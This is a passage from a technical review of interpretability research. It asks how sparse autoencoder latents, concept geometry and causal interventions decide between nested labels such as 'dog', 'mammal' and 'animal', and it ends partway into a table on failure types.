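In every multi-level design that Cao and colleagues compared, researchers must choose the number of levels and the size of each. They used either two levels, with 6,144 and 18,432 latents, or four, with 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752. These sizes are multiples of the length of GPT-2 Small's activation vectors and aren't based on any measurement of its concepts. Training determines which inputs fall under which latent. In one four-level tree, it separated company names from a more general latent and then divided them further. So the groupings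 at least partly reflect structure in the activations, although the number of levels does not.

Researchers could estimate how much depends on the tree's design by comparing trees with different numbers of levels for the same network. If a "mammal" latent appeared between "animal" and "dog" in trees of every depth that had room for it, that would be evidence that the activations favour this level. If it appeared only for particular level sizes, it would reflect the tree's design more than the network.

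## Nested concepts observed in trained language models

Unlike a Tree SAE, an ordinary SAE has no built-in levels, so if its latents turn out to be nested as "dog", "mammal" and "animal" are, the nesting must come from the data, the language model or the training. Zhang and colleagues looked for nesting of this kind in 36 SAEs for one language model. (They are the group that treats a concept as nothing more than its extension, not the group that wrote *HiPACE*.)

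### Latents and concepts as sets of inputs

Their framework also treats each latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. If A is a set of inputs, f(A) is the set of latents that are active on every input in A. If M is a set of latents, g(M) is the set of inputs on which every latent in M is active. Applying f to a concept and then g to the result gives the smallest set that contains the concept and consists of all the inputs on which some group of latents is active together. Zhang and colleagues call this set the concept's description.

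Suppose there are four inputs and three latents.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | active | active | silent |
| cat | active | active | active |
| lizard | active | silent | silent |
| chair | silent | silent | active |

The two maps then give each concept a description.

| Concept | Latents active on all its inputs | Description |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 2, 3 | cat |
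| dog | 1, 2 | dog, cat |
| mammal | 1, 2 | dog, cat |
| animal | 1 | dog, cat, lizard |

"Dog" and "mammal" have the same description, although one is narrower than the other, so the choice between them depends on where a researcher starts. Looking for the latents that cover "dog" leads to latents 1 and 2, but looking for a label for latents 1 and 2 leads to "mammal", which matches their shared inputs exactly. A fourth latent that was active only on the dog would separate the two concepts. So would a rule that counted inactive latents, because the dog is the only input on which latents 1 and 2 are active and latent 3 is inactive. The maps leave out inactive latents because a description that fixed the state of every latent could cover too few inputs to be useful.

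The maps obey a simple law:

A ⊆ g(M) exactly when M ⊆ f(A)

The set A lies inside the shared inputs of M exactly when every latent in M is active on all of A. Widening a concept can therefore remove latents from its list but never add any, which is why "cat" has three latents and "animal" has one.

A set of inputs that equals its own description, together with its latents, is a formal concept as defined earlier, with latents as the attributes. The formal concepts, ordered by inclusion, form a concept lattice. The example has five: all four inputs (no latents), the three animals (latent 1), the two mammals (latents 1 and 2), the cat and the chair (latent 3), and the cat alone (all three latents). The lattice is not a tree, because the concept containing only the cat has two parents, the pair of mammals and the pair of cat and chair.

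### Apparent hierarchies in artificial data

Zhang and colleagues first applied the framework to artificial data in which they knew every concept. The data were points in a plane, arranged in 12 partly overlapping clusters. Each cluster was a concept, and none was a parent or child of another. The team trained more than 2,000 SAEs on these points and computed the description of each concept.

Many descriptions nevertheless contained other concepts. When about two latents were active per input, 59% of the concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs shared a description with another concept. (In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active whenever its score is positive, regardless of the other latents.) When about 64 latents were active per input, about three quarters of the concepts had a description that contained no other whole concept.

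The nesting was also asymmetric. The description of an inner cluster covered 92–95% of its neighbour further out, on average, while the description of an outer cluster covered only 70–73% of its neighbour further in. The shape of the latents probably explains this. In a plane, a ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line. A line can separate a cluster at the edge from all the others, but if a central cluster is on the active side, some outer clusters usually are too. A researcher who saw only the latents might infer that the inner concepts were parents of the outer ones, even though the pattern came entirely from the positions of the clusters.

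This affects how latents are labelled. For each concept, they selected the combination of latents with the highest F1, then labelled that combination with whichever concept it fitted best. The label can be wrong because the best combination for one concept may fit another concept better. For concepts whose description contained another whole concept (which they call parents), the label was wrong in 83% of cases for ReLU SAEs and 80% for TopK SAEs. For concepts that lay inside another's description and contained none themselves (children), it was wrong in only 2.5% and 4.8% of cases. The wrong label was usually the concept with the largest share inside the description. By analogy, the latents that were best at finding animals would often be labelled "dog". The analogy is loose because these parents and children are neighbours in a plane and differ in position rather than generality.

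Labelling latents one at a time may also miss a concept that several latents represent together. In a separate artificial dataset, the best single ReLU latent identified a cluster surrounded by others with an F1 of 0.405, while requiring seven latents to be active together raised the F1 to 0.887. Each of the seven excluded different neighbouring clusters, and none would have been given the concept's label on its own.

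### Letters in Gemma 2 2B

For a real language model, they used the first-letter task in which Chanin and colleagues had found absorption. The inputs were 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B, all made up of English letters with or without a leading space. The SAEs were ReLU and TopK designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at six levels of sparsity each.

The exact maps fail on such data because real latents miss some inputs, and an input drops out of the description if even one of the required latents misses it. If ten latents each independently missed a random tenth of a letter's tokens, all ten would be active together on only 35% of them (0.9¹⁰). Zhang and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition so that a set counts as lying inside another if at least 70% of it does. Among the latents that fire on at least 70% of a concept's tokens, they choose the one that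 fires on the fewest tokens overall, and the concept's node is the set of tokens that activate it. If no latent qualifies, or if the chosen one fires on more than half of all tokens, the concept has no node.

The node matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of an SAE and a letter, meaning that at least 70% of each lay inside the other. In another 55%, the node held the letter and no other whole letter, but also many extra tokens. These nodes typically contained 97% of the letter's tokens and were 2.7 times as large as the letter. Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead of the smallest one gave the same 5%.

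The extra tokens were unusually likely to have the letter in second position. Depending on the SAE and the letter, a node contained 25–90% of the tokens with its letter second, but only 3–27% of those without it in either of the first two positions. The node for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox", in which the letter begins the second word. Zhang and colleagues describe the concept the latents represent as roughly "the letter near the start". This is slightly wider than "starts with the letter", and a list of candidates written in advance would probably have missed it.

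Common methods of checking a label would have missed the difference. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, labeled each node by writing a rule after seeing 30 tokens inside the node and 30 outside it. Given only the rule, the model then picked out the held-out tokens that satisfied it. One rule for the node of "b" had an F1 of 0.93 on the held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

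The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, which can hide a label that is too broad. For example, if a node covers 5,000 of 100,000 tokens, a rule that accepts 95% of the tokens inside it and 8% of those outside will accept 4,750 tokens inside the node and 7,600 outside it.

| Test set | Inside, accepted | Inside, rejected | Outside, accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens inside, 500 outside | 475 | 25 | 40 | 0.94 |
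| All 100,000 tokens | 4,750 | 250 | 7,600 | 0.55 |

The rule makes the same kinds of error in both tests. But the whole vocabulary has 19 times as many tokens outside the node as inside it, so there the rule wrongly accepts more tokens than it correctly accepts. Equal sampling therefore favours the parent among nested labels, as top-and-random sampling did for correlation.

### What became of 58,104 nested pairs

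They next compared 1,614 pairs of nested human concepts in each of the 36 SAEs, for a total of 58,104 cases. Most pairs were prefixes and letters. They also wrote lists of English words, such as weekdays and months, and placed these lists in groups such as "time". For each pair, they checked whether the node of the narrower concept lay inside the node of the wider one.

| Narrower and wider concept | Nested | Same node | Not nested | Wider concept has no node |
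|---|---|---|---|---|
| "st" in "s" and similar | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| "str" in "st" and similar | 0.9% | 39.4% | 32.3% | 27.0% |
| Weekdays in time and similar | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| All pairs | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

In the few remaining cases, the order was reversed. Two concepts that share a node are like "dog" and "mammal" in the four-input example, which had the same description. The SAE has no suitable latent for "starts with wa", so the smallest latent that covers these tokens is the one for "w".

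The pairs that are not nested are more surprising, and they are not an artifact of the method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each prefix with a random subset of its letter of the same size, only 1.4% of the pairs failed to nest. The cause seems to be that the latents respond to a letter near the start of a token. In one SAE, the tokens that start with "tw" activated both the latent for "t" and the latent for "w". The "w" latent fired on fewer tokens, so it became the node of "tw", and only 6% of that latent's tokens were in the node of "t". Like the cat, "tw" therefore has two parents among the latents, although it belongs only under "t" in the human hierarchy.

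However, a wider latent can still cover the narrower concept when the nodes do not form a hierarchy. For example, if the "time" latent is active on weekdays but the most specific latent for weekdays is also active on many other tokens, the pair counts as not nested. An analyst who only wanted to know whether "time" covers Mondays would still get the right answer. Where the wider concept had a node, the narrower one lay inside that node in 78–98% of cases.

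The weekday result is the closest to "dog" and "animal", since its lists are related by meaning. But it is based on 11 pairs, each made up of a list and a group, compared in 36 SAEs for the same model. There was a list of animals, but no list of mammals or dogs inside it.

Zhang and colleagues set the 70% cut-off by hand and only partly checked how much the results depend on it. With exact inclusion, if A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then A lies inside C. This need not hold at 70%, because the part of A inside B may lie outside C. Under the relaxed relation, dogs can therefore count as mammals and mammals as animals without dogs counting as animals. A stricter cut-off would reduce this problem but leave more concepts without a node. With exact coverage, the wider concept had no node in 96% of the pairs.

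### Starting from the latents

The comparison so far starts with human concepts. Zhang and colleagues started with latents instead. They paired each lower latent with its upper latent, the smallest latent that contained at least 70% of the lower latent's tokens. They then tested whether each pair was a hypernym pair, meaning that the narrower concept is a kind of the wider one. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a rule for each latent. A pair passed if the upper latent's rule accepted the lower latent's held-out tokens and the lower latent's rule rejected the rest of the upper latent's tokens.

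| Share of tokens on which the upper latent fires | Pairs tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

One successful example placed latents for Reuters and CNN under a latent for news media. In the control pairs, an unrelated latent of the same size replaced the upper one, and none of these pairs passed. This is evidence that some latents are nested in a way people can recognise.

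But such pairs are a small minority. For 87% of the latents that lie under another, the upper latent fires on more than 10% of tokens. Even if the upper latent fired on less than 1% of tokens in all the other cases, only about 12% of all pairs would be hypernym pairs at the rates in the table. Very active latents contain many others simply because they fire so often, as with the false parents that Cao and colleagues found.

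Combinations of latents were sometimes easier to label than the latents themselves. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that fired together far more often than chance, and had the language model write a rule for the tokens on which both were active. The rule had an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of the pairs. For example, a latent for names from the ancient world and a latent for words meaning "outdated" were both active on words such as "fossil" and "antiquity". Only 1–4% of the rules for tokens on which one latent was active without the other had an F1 above 0.7. This is evidence against labels such as "mammal AND NOT dog" for language-model latents, at least for pairs as closely associated as these.

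### Absorption as overlap

In Chanin and colleagues' account of absorption, a child latent fires in place of its parent on some tokens. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in these SAEs, but none was nested inside the latent it replaced. About half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the replaced latent's letter.

The main example comes from a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents. Its latent for "s near the start" did not fire on 682 of the test tokens that start with "s". Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and one latent alone absorbed 306. That latent fired on 4,379 tokens, but only 56% of them started with "s". The rest contained "st" elsewhere, as in "estanding" and "RestController". The two latents stand for concepts that overlap, but neither concept is a kind of the other. Only the "st" latent fired on the tokens that fit both.

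No absorbing latent lay inside its parent latent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. By definition, the parent latent does not fire on absorbed tokens, so they fall outside its set even if the absorbing concept is a true child. Even a latent that fired only on forms of "short" could fail the test for this reason. The tokens that do not start with the letter are better evidence because they also lie outside the human concept. Chanin and colleagues' proof does not cover these tokens, since it assumes that the child always implies the parent.

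When a parent latent fails to fire in a TopK SAE, the reason is often that other latents scored higher. When only 20 latents could be active, the parent latent had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where a narrower latent fired in its place, but it was not among the 20 highest.

The number of active latents can change the relation between the same two concepts, even when the language model stays the same. For TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the main latent for a letter fired when a narrower latent for part of that letter did. The share was 41% with 40 active latents, 91% with 160, and 99% with 640. But with 640, the main latent also fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. For the letter s, the best label for the main latent would be "starts with s, with many exceptions" at 40 active latents, something close to "starts with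 s" at 160, and a description that covers a third of the alphabet at 640.

### A geometry for parents and children

Researchers can look for a hierarchy in the directions of vectors as well as in activation sets. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, claimed that a language model stores parent and child concepts in a specific geometric arrangement.

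Their work concerns the last step of the model. The model turns a text x into a vector λ(x), and every token y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y), called its unembedding. The probability of y as the next token is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. They first apply a whitening transformation, which shifts and rescales the unembeddings so that they have the same spread in every direction and no correlation between directions. From a list of words for a concept, they then estimate the concept's vector ℓ. For a parent and child such as "animal" and "mammal", the claim is

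ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The offset from the parent concept's vector to the child's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. As Nava and Wyart (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, replacing "bird" with "fish" should change which animal the model writes about, but not whether it writes about an animal. The offset between two kinds of animal should therefore have no component along the "animal" vector.

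If this were exactly right, a direction's values could indicate its level. Suppose each step down the hierarchy adds a new perpendicular offset of length 1. Then "animal" has length 1, "mammal" √2 and "dog" √3. The table gives each vector's dot product with the vectors for four things.

| Direction | dog | cat | lizard | chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mammal | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
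| dog | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three directions give positive values for every animal, so they have the same activation set at a threshold of zero. But the "animal" direction gives every animal the same value, while the "dog" direction gives higher values the closer an animal is to a dog. The earlier feature with the values 8, 3 and 1 had this graded pattern. Different scores gave it different labels, but the geometry would support "dog".

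A researcher would still need word lists for "dog", "mammal" and "animal" to find their vectors, so the method could choose only among concepts somebody had already named. It would also have to allow for latents that carry only the last offset. Such a latent would be 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, and "dog" would again be a reasonable label.

Park and colleagues tested the claim on Google's Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, using 957 nested concepts from WordNet. The version published in 2025 added Meta's LLaMA-3. In their conference slides, they compared the similarities between the concept vectors with distances in the WordNet hierarchy and with the similarities between shuffled vectors.

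### Perpendicular vectors for nonsense categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this test would succeed for almost any categories. Its experiments used the original code with new word lists. The vectors for "joy" and "sadness" came out nearly perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random, unrelated objects gave the same result, and real animal categories did too when random numbers replaced the model's unembeddings.

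A vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, shows why. Whitening makes their vectors perpendicular, and each can have length 1. Now invent the category "blegg" for a, b and c, and within it the category "lant" for a alone. The vector for "lant" is a, and the vector for "blegg" is the average (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of the two is 1/3, and so is the squared length of the "blegg" vector, so

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

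(The original example uses the sum a + b + c, which gives −2, but Park and colleagues' scaling gives the average.) The calculation works whenever the smaller word list is part of the larger one, which is true of every hierarchy that a person writes down, sensible or not.

A real model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. The conference version of the critique calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". A control with shuffled vectors does not fully answer this objection, because shuffling separates each vector from its word list, while the nonsense categories keep the two together.

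The objection leaves open whether language models have a hierarchy, but it shows that this test would give much the same result either way. A researcher therefore cannot conclude from the test that a model uses "mammal" as well as "dog" and "animal", since a made-up level between "dog" and "animal" would pass too.

### Hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart offer a test that random vectors should not pass. They observe that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". They assume that the tendency of two words to occur together depends only on their distance in the hierarchy and decreases as that distance grows.

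From this they derive how embeddings based on such statistics should vary. The principal components of a set of vectors are the directions in which it varies most. In an idealised hierarchy of organisms, the first component has the same sign for all words. The second gives plants and animals opposite signs, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Broad divisions come before fine ones because they account for more of the variation. With the decay they fitted to real text, the split between plants and animals has about one and a half times the variance of the one between birds and fish.

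This order appears in word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. Since even word2vec shows it, the order need not come from any special mechanism for handling categories. It also holds when the concept vectors are not exactly perpendicular.

The order of the components measures breadth without depending on an activation threshold. But a component stands for a contrast between branches rather than a category. For example, a direction that is positive for animals and negative for plants could get the label "animal" or "animal rather than plant", and it is not the direction that separates animals from chairs.

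### Do the two hierarchies conflict?

Park and colleagues describe a model whose vectors follow the human hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues describe SAEs that keep fewer than 1% of nested pairs in order. They also report that the encoder directions of a latent and its upper latent are nearly perpendicular, so the angle between them does not reveal the nesting. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues' finding, because a child vector that includes its parent's vector cannot be perpendicular to it.

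The nesting that Zhang and colleagues observed is not necessarily a case of absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, a dog's activation is the sum of the parent's direction p and a perpendicular direction c. Without absorption, the "animal" latent's encoder detects p and the "dog" latent's encoder detects c, so the SAE would produce the angles that Zhang and colleagues observed. The "dog" latent would be active only where "animal" was too, because c never occurs without p in the data, which is also how Zhang and colleagues explain the nesting. Full absorption would give a different angle, with a cosine of about −0.7 if p and c have the same length.

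The disagreement over order is harder to resolve, partly because the studies start from different places. Park and colleagues estimate a vector for each concept on a human-made list, so the way the lists are nested affects the result. Zhang and colleagues start with the trained latents and look for the nearest match, but the latents may divide the tokens differently. The studies also use different models, layers and kinds of concept, mostly meanings in one and spellings in the other.

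A fair comparison would need both methods at the same layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the original method covers only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, which excludes pairs such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player". It proposes a method for intermediate layers, which one could use to estimate vectors for "weekday" and "time" at the layer where the weekday latents escaped the "time" node, with nonsense groups as a control. If the real pair showed a hierarchy that the nonsense groups lacked, the SAE would have lost a hierarchy present in the language model, and labels based on the latents would misstate how the model relates the two concepts.

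## Causal tests of what a feature does

Activation sets and directions don't show how a feature affects later layers and, through them, the output. Two nested labels that fit the same activations may still lead to different predictions about these effects. Researchers test these predictions with interventions, which change the feature's value while the network runs.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

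For an SAE latent with strength f(x) and direction d, an intervention replaces the activation vector x with

x′ = x + (v − f(x))·d

where v is the value that the researcher chooses. The later layers then process x′ instead of x, and the researcher compares the output with that of an unchanged run. The common interventions differ in how they set v.

Ablation sets v to zero. If the model becomes less likely to continue a sentence about a dog with "barks", the latent was contributing to that prediction. Ablation changes nothing on inputs where the latent was inactive, so it can only reveal effects on inputs in the activation set. It can also miss a real contribution. If a "dog" latent and a "pet" latent are each enough to make the model predict "eats", ablating just one leaves the prediction unchanged.

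Steering sets v to a high value, often on text unrelated to the feature. It therefore works on inputs where ablation does not, but the chosen value may be higher than any the network produces by itself.

An interchange intervention takes v from another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input, such as a sentence about a dog, and records the latent's value, v. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, such as a sentence about a chair, and replaces the latent's value with v. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that this limits the intervention to values that actual inputs produce. The combination of base input and value can still be new, since perhaps no ordinary sentence about a chair gives the latent the value it has for a dog.

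### Active on dogs, with effects that fit any animal

Suppose a language model has a latent that is active only where the text mentions a dog. If the latent's effects match one of the three concepts, raising its value should make words that are true of that concept more likely.

| Next word | True of | Effect fits "dog" | Effect fits "mammal" | Effect fits "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barks | dogs | raised | unchanged | unchanged |
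| suckles | mammals | raised | raised | unchanged |
| eats | all animals | raised | raised | raised |
| rusts | no animal | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

A wider concept covers more inputs but supports fewer conclusions, because whatever is true of every animal is also true of every dog. So if strengthening a feature makes the model more likely to output "eats", that doesn't favour "animal" over "dog". A rise in "eats" with no change in "barks" or "suckles" would be evidence for "animal".

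Suppose a latent activates on dogs but not on cats or lizards, and it makes words that are true of any animal more likely. Its inputs then fit "dog", while its effects fit "animal". More data on its inputs or effects would only confirm this mismatch, so an accurate description would need to include both.

Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on forms of the word "short", but removing it lowered the model's score for the letter S, so its effect on that task fitted the wider concept "starts with S". Likewise, if a "dog" latent has absorbed the animal direction, its effects will fit "animal" on a task that depends only on that direction, but may fit "dog" on a task about barking. A label based on effects therefore depends on which tasks the researcher tests.

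### Descriptions written from outputs

Most labelling methods use only the inputs that activate a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with two that use outputs. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. This takes one calculation and no input text, but it ignores the effect of any layers between the feature and the output. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and averages the change in each token's score. In both methods, a language model then writes a description from the most affected tokens.

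Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of about 12,000 features from four language models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher mean activation. For the output test, the model containing the feature continued three short openings, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four strengths, which gave 12 texts. They produced 12 more texts the same way for each of two randomly chosen features. A judge model read the description and chose one of the three sets as the match, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Because too much clamping ruins the text, they matched the strengths by how far each one shifted the model's next-token probabilities.

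Descriptions based on inputs generally did better on the input test and those based on outputs did better on the output test, with some gaps as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a study by Paulo and others in which several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score.

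They then compared input descriptions with VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41 |
| Output description is broader | 23 |
| Each describes a different aspect, and together they say more | 23 |
| No clear relation | 13 |

One feature of the complementary kind was active on text about business and competition and promoted words about war. Together, the input text and the promoted words suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

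The 23 features with broader output descriptions resemble the latent that is active on dogs and promotes words about animals, so the mismatch may be common. But VocabProj doesn't intervene on the model, and a list of isolated words lacks the context that would make a description specific. The comparison also had no category for output descriptions narrower than the input ones.

Neither test was designed to choose between nested labels. If clamping a feature produces texts about animals, a judge will match them to the description over texts from two random features, whether the description says "dog" or "animal". On the input test, the description "animal" could pass even if the feature responds only to dogs, as long as one of the five sentences mentions a dog. A harder output test would replace the random features with ones for cats and lizards.

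Researchers can also use a latent's effect on the model's output to choose which inputs to test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that no text in a large dataset had activated, and built prompts from the words that each latent affected. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in SAEs trained on the model's main stream of activations, and 9% of those in SAEs trained on the outputs of individual layers. If a latent known only from pictures of dogs affected the word "eats", that would be a reason to test it on cats and lizards.

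Golimblevskaia and colleagues use both inputs and outputs to describe a feature, without clamping it. Their method removes text that did not contribute to an activation and marks the words generated afterwards that the feature influenced. It also groups the inputs by the earlier components that activated the feature. A language model describes each group separately, then merges the descriptions. If one set of components activated the feature on dogs and another on cats, the groups would get separate descriptions, and the language model would have to choose a level such as "pet", "mammal" or "animal" when it merged them.

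### The pigeon and the scarlet target

When a feature's inputs and effects fit different labels, the better label may depend on what it should explain. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "because the target was scarlet" and "because the target was red" are both true, but the second explanation seems better, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. "Because the target was coloured" would be too broad, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue one.

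According to the principle of proportionality, the better explanation cites the property whose changes track the effect. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating proportionality as a requirement on good explanations. Others read Yablo as making a claim about causation itself.

For the latent that is active on dogs, the principle selects different properties for different effects. "Dog" is the right property for explaining why the latent is active, because replacing the dog with a cat makes the latent inactive. "Animal" would be too broad, like "coloured".

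Which property explains why the model predicts "eats" depends on the model's other latents. Suppose separate latents for cats and lizards also raise "eats". Replacing the dog with a cat then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the right property is "animal", and "dog" is too narrow, like "scarlet". If no other latent raises "eats", replacing the dog removes the prediction, and "dog" is the right property for this effect too. Steering only the latent that responds to the dog would give the same result in both networks, so a researcher has to examine the rest of the network to know which explanation is proportional.

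### What the listener has to decide

Harding and colleagues derive the preference for "red" from how people communicate. On their account, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener make a decision:

goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

In their version of the example, Bob has seen the pigeon peck at the scarlet target and wants to buy more targets. He knows that scarlet works, but not whether crimson does or whether blue does, which leaves four possibilities. He gets a reward of 1 if he buys exactly the colours that work and 0 otherwise. Alice knows that scarlet and crimson work.

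If Bob considers the possibilities equally likely, he has a 1 in 4 chance of buying the right set without an explanation. If Alice says "because it is red", he knows crimson works. He also reasons that she would have said "coloured" if blue worked too, so he buys scarlet and crimson. The goodness is 1 − 1/4, or 3/4. If she says "because it is scarlet", he assumes she would have used a wider word if one applied, so he buys only scarlet. The goodness is 0 − 1/4, or −1/4, so this true explanation is worse than none.

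The available words affect what Bob infers. Alice might avoid saying "scarlet or blue" because it is cumbersome, even if those were the colours that worked. If she said "scarlet", Bob could then still rule out crimson but not blue. Labels for features may have the same problem. If the accurate description is "dogs and wolves but not foxes", a labeller may shorten it to "dog", and a reader can't tell whether the feature excludes wolves or the labeller found them too awkward to mention.

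The account also explains why researchers might want different labels for one latent. "Dog" is more useful to someone who wants to detect dogs and needs to know what activates the latent, whereas "animal" is more useful to someone who plans to clamp it and needs to know which words will become more likely. The labeller for a public database doesn't know what decisions readers will make, so Harding and colleagues weight the possible decisions by their likelihood. A longer description of both the latent's inputs and its effects would probably be best, unless length matters a lot.

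Once the decision is fixed, this gives a precise way to choose the level. However, it describes what makes an explanation good, and a label could be useful to a particular listener without being what the feature represents.

### When a network realises a high-level variable

So far, each intervention has tested one effect. Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about how several steps fit together. The hypothesis is a small causal model, which consists of variables and rules for calculating each variable from others. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of these variables, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the small model. Geiger and colleagues require that

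τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the map covers. Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, H_ω(i) is the small model after the corresponding one, and Run gives the resulting values. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must therefore give the same answer as making the translated intervention on the small model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. They then construct a neural network that realises it. Two of its neurons have the values

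h₁ = max(0, A₁ − A₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, A₂ − A₁)

The variable B₁ corresponds to this pair of neurons and is 1 when h₁ = h₂. Neither neuron alone realises B₁. For example, h₁ is 0 when both inputs are 0, and also when A₁ is 0 and A₂ is 1.

An interchange intervention can test the claim. On the base input 0, 1, 1, 1, B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so C is 0. On the source input 0, 0, 1, 1, B₁ is 1 and both neurons have the value 0. Copying those two values into the base run corresponds to setting B₁ to 1, which should change C to 1, and the network's output does change this way. The share of tested swaps that have the predicted outcome is called interchange intervention accuracy.

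The same test can compare labels for the dog latent. If the latent realises a variable for "animal" that makes "eats" more likely when it is 1, then copying the latent's value from a sentence about a cat into one about a chair should make "eats" more likely. The latent is inactive on the cat, so the copy changes nothing and this hypothesis fails. The hypothesis that the latent realises "dog", and that the presence of a dog makes "eats" more likely, correctly predicts no change. Under this hypothesis, the variable stands for the narrower concept, while the wider one appears in the rule for the variable's effect.

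If the latents for dogs, cats and lizards all raise "eats", the three together may realise the variable "animal" even though none does alone. The map would set that variable to 1 whenever any of the three is active, and the researcher would copy all three values at once. The labels "dog" for one latent and "animal" for the group are then both correct.

But if every animal in the source inputs is a dog, the variables "dog" and "animal" have the same value for each source input. Both hypotheses then predict the same result for every swap, just as both labels had the same fit score on the reduced probe set.

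### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even if a hypothesis gets a perfect score on a causal test, its rivals may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask how many explanations of the same behaviour would pass. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call explanations identifiable if exactly one of them meets a fixed set of standards. They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

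In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 interpretations in total.

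They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could implement them. They found 159 mappings with an interchange accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm.

An interpretation can be ambiguous between nested logic gates, just as a label can be ambiguous between nested concepts. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 when both its inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5, and the cases where AND is true are a subset of those where OR is true. The procedure that Méloux and colleagues used tries every way of dividing the activations, so it would test both readings and keep each one that leads to a consistent account of the later neurons.

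As the hidden layer size increased from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are lower bounds because the search left out the largest circuits.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. This suggests that networks that perform more tasks have fewer alternative explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

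Most of these explanations differ in location or in the choice of gates, not in how general a concept is, so the counts don't indicate how many nested labels fit a typical latent. But they show that high interchange accuracy for "dog" is weak evidence against "mammal" until someone has tested "mammal" too.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings about neural networks, including reports that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights. It distinguishes four types of failure, and each can affect a choice between nested labels.

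| Failure | Example with nested labels |
|---|---|
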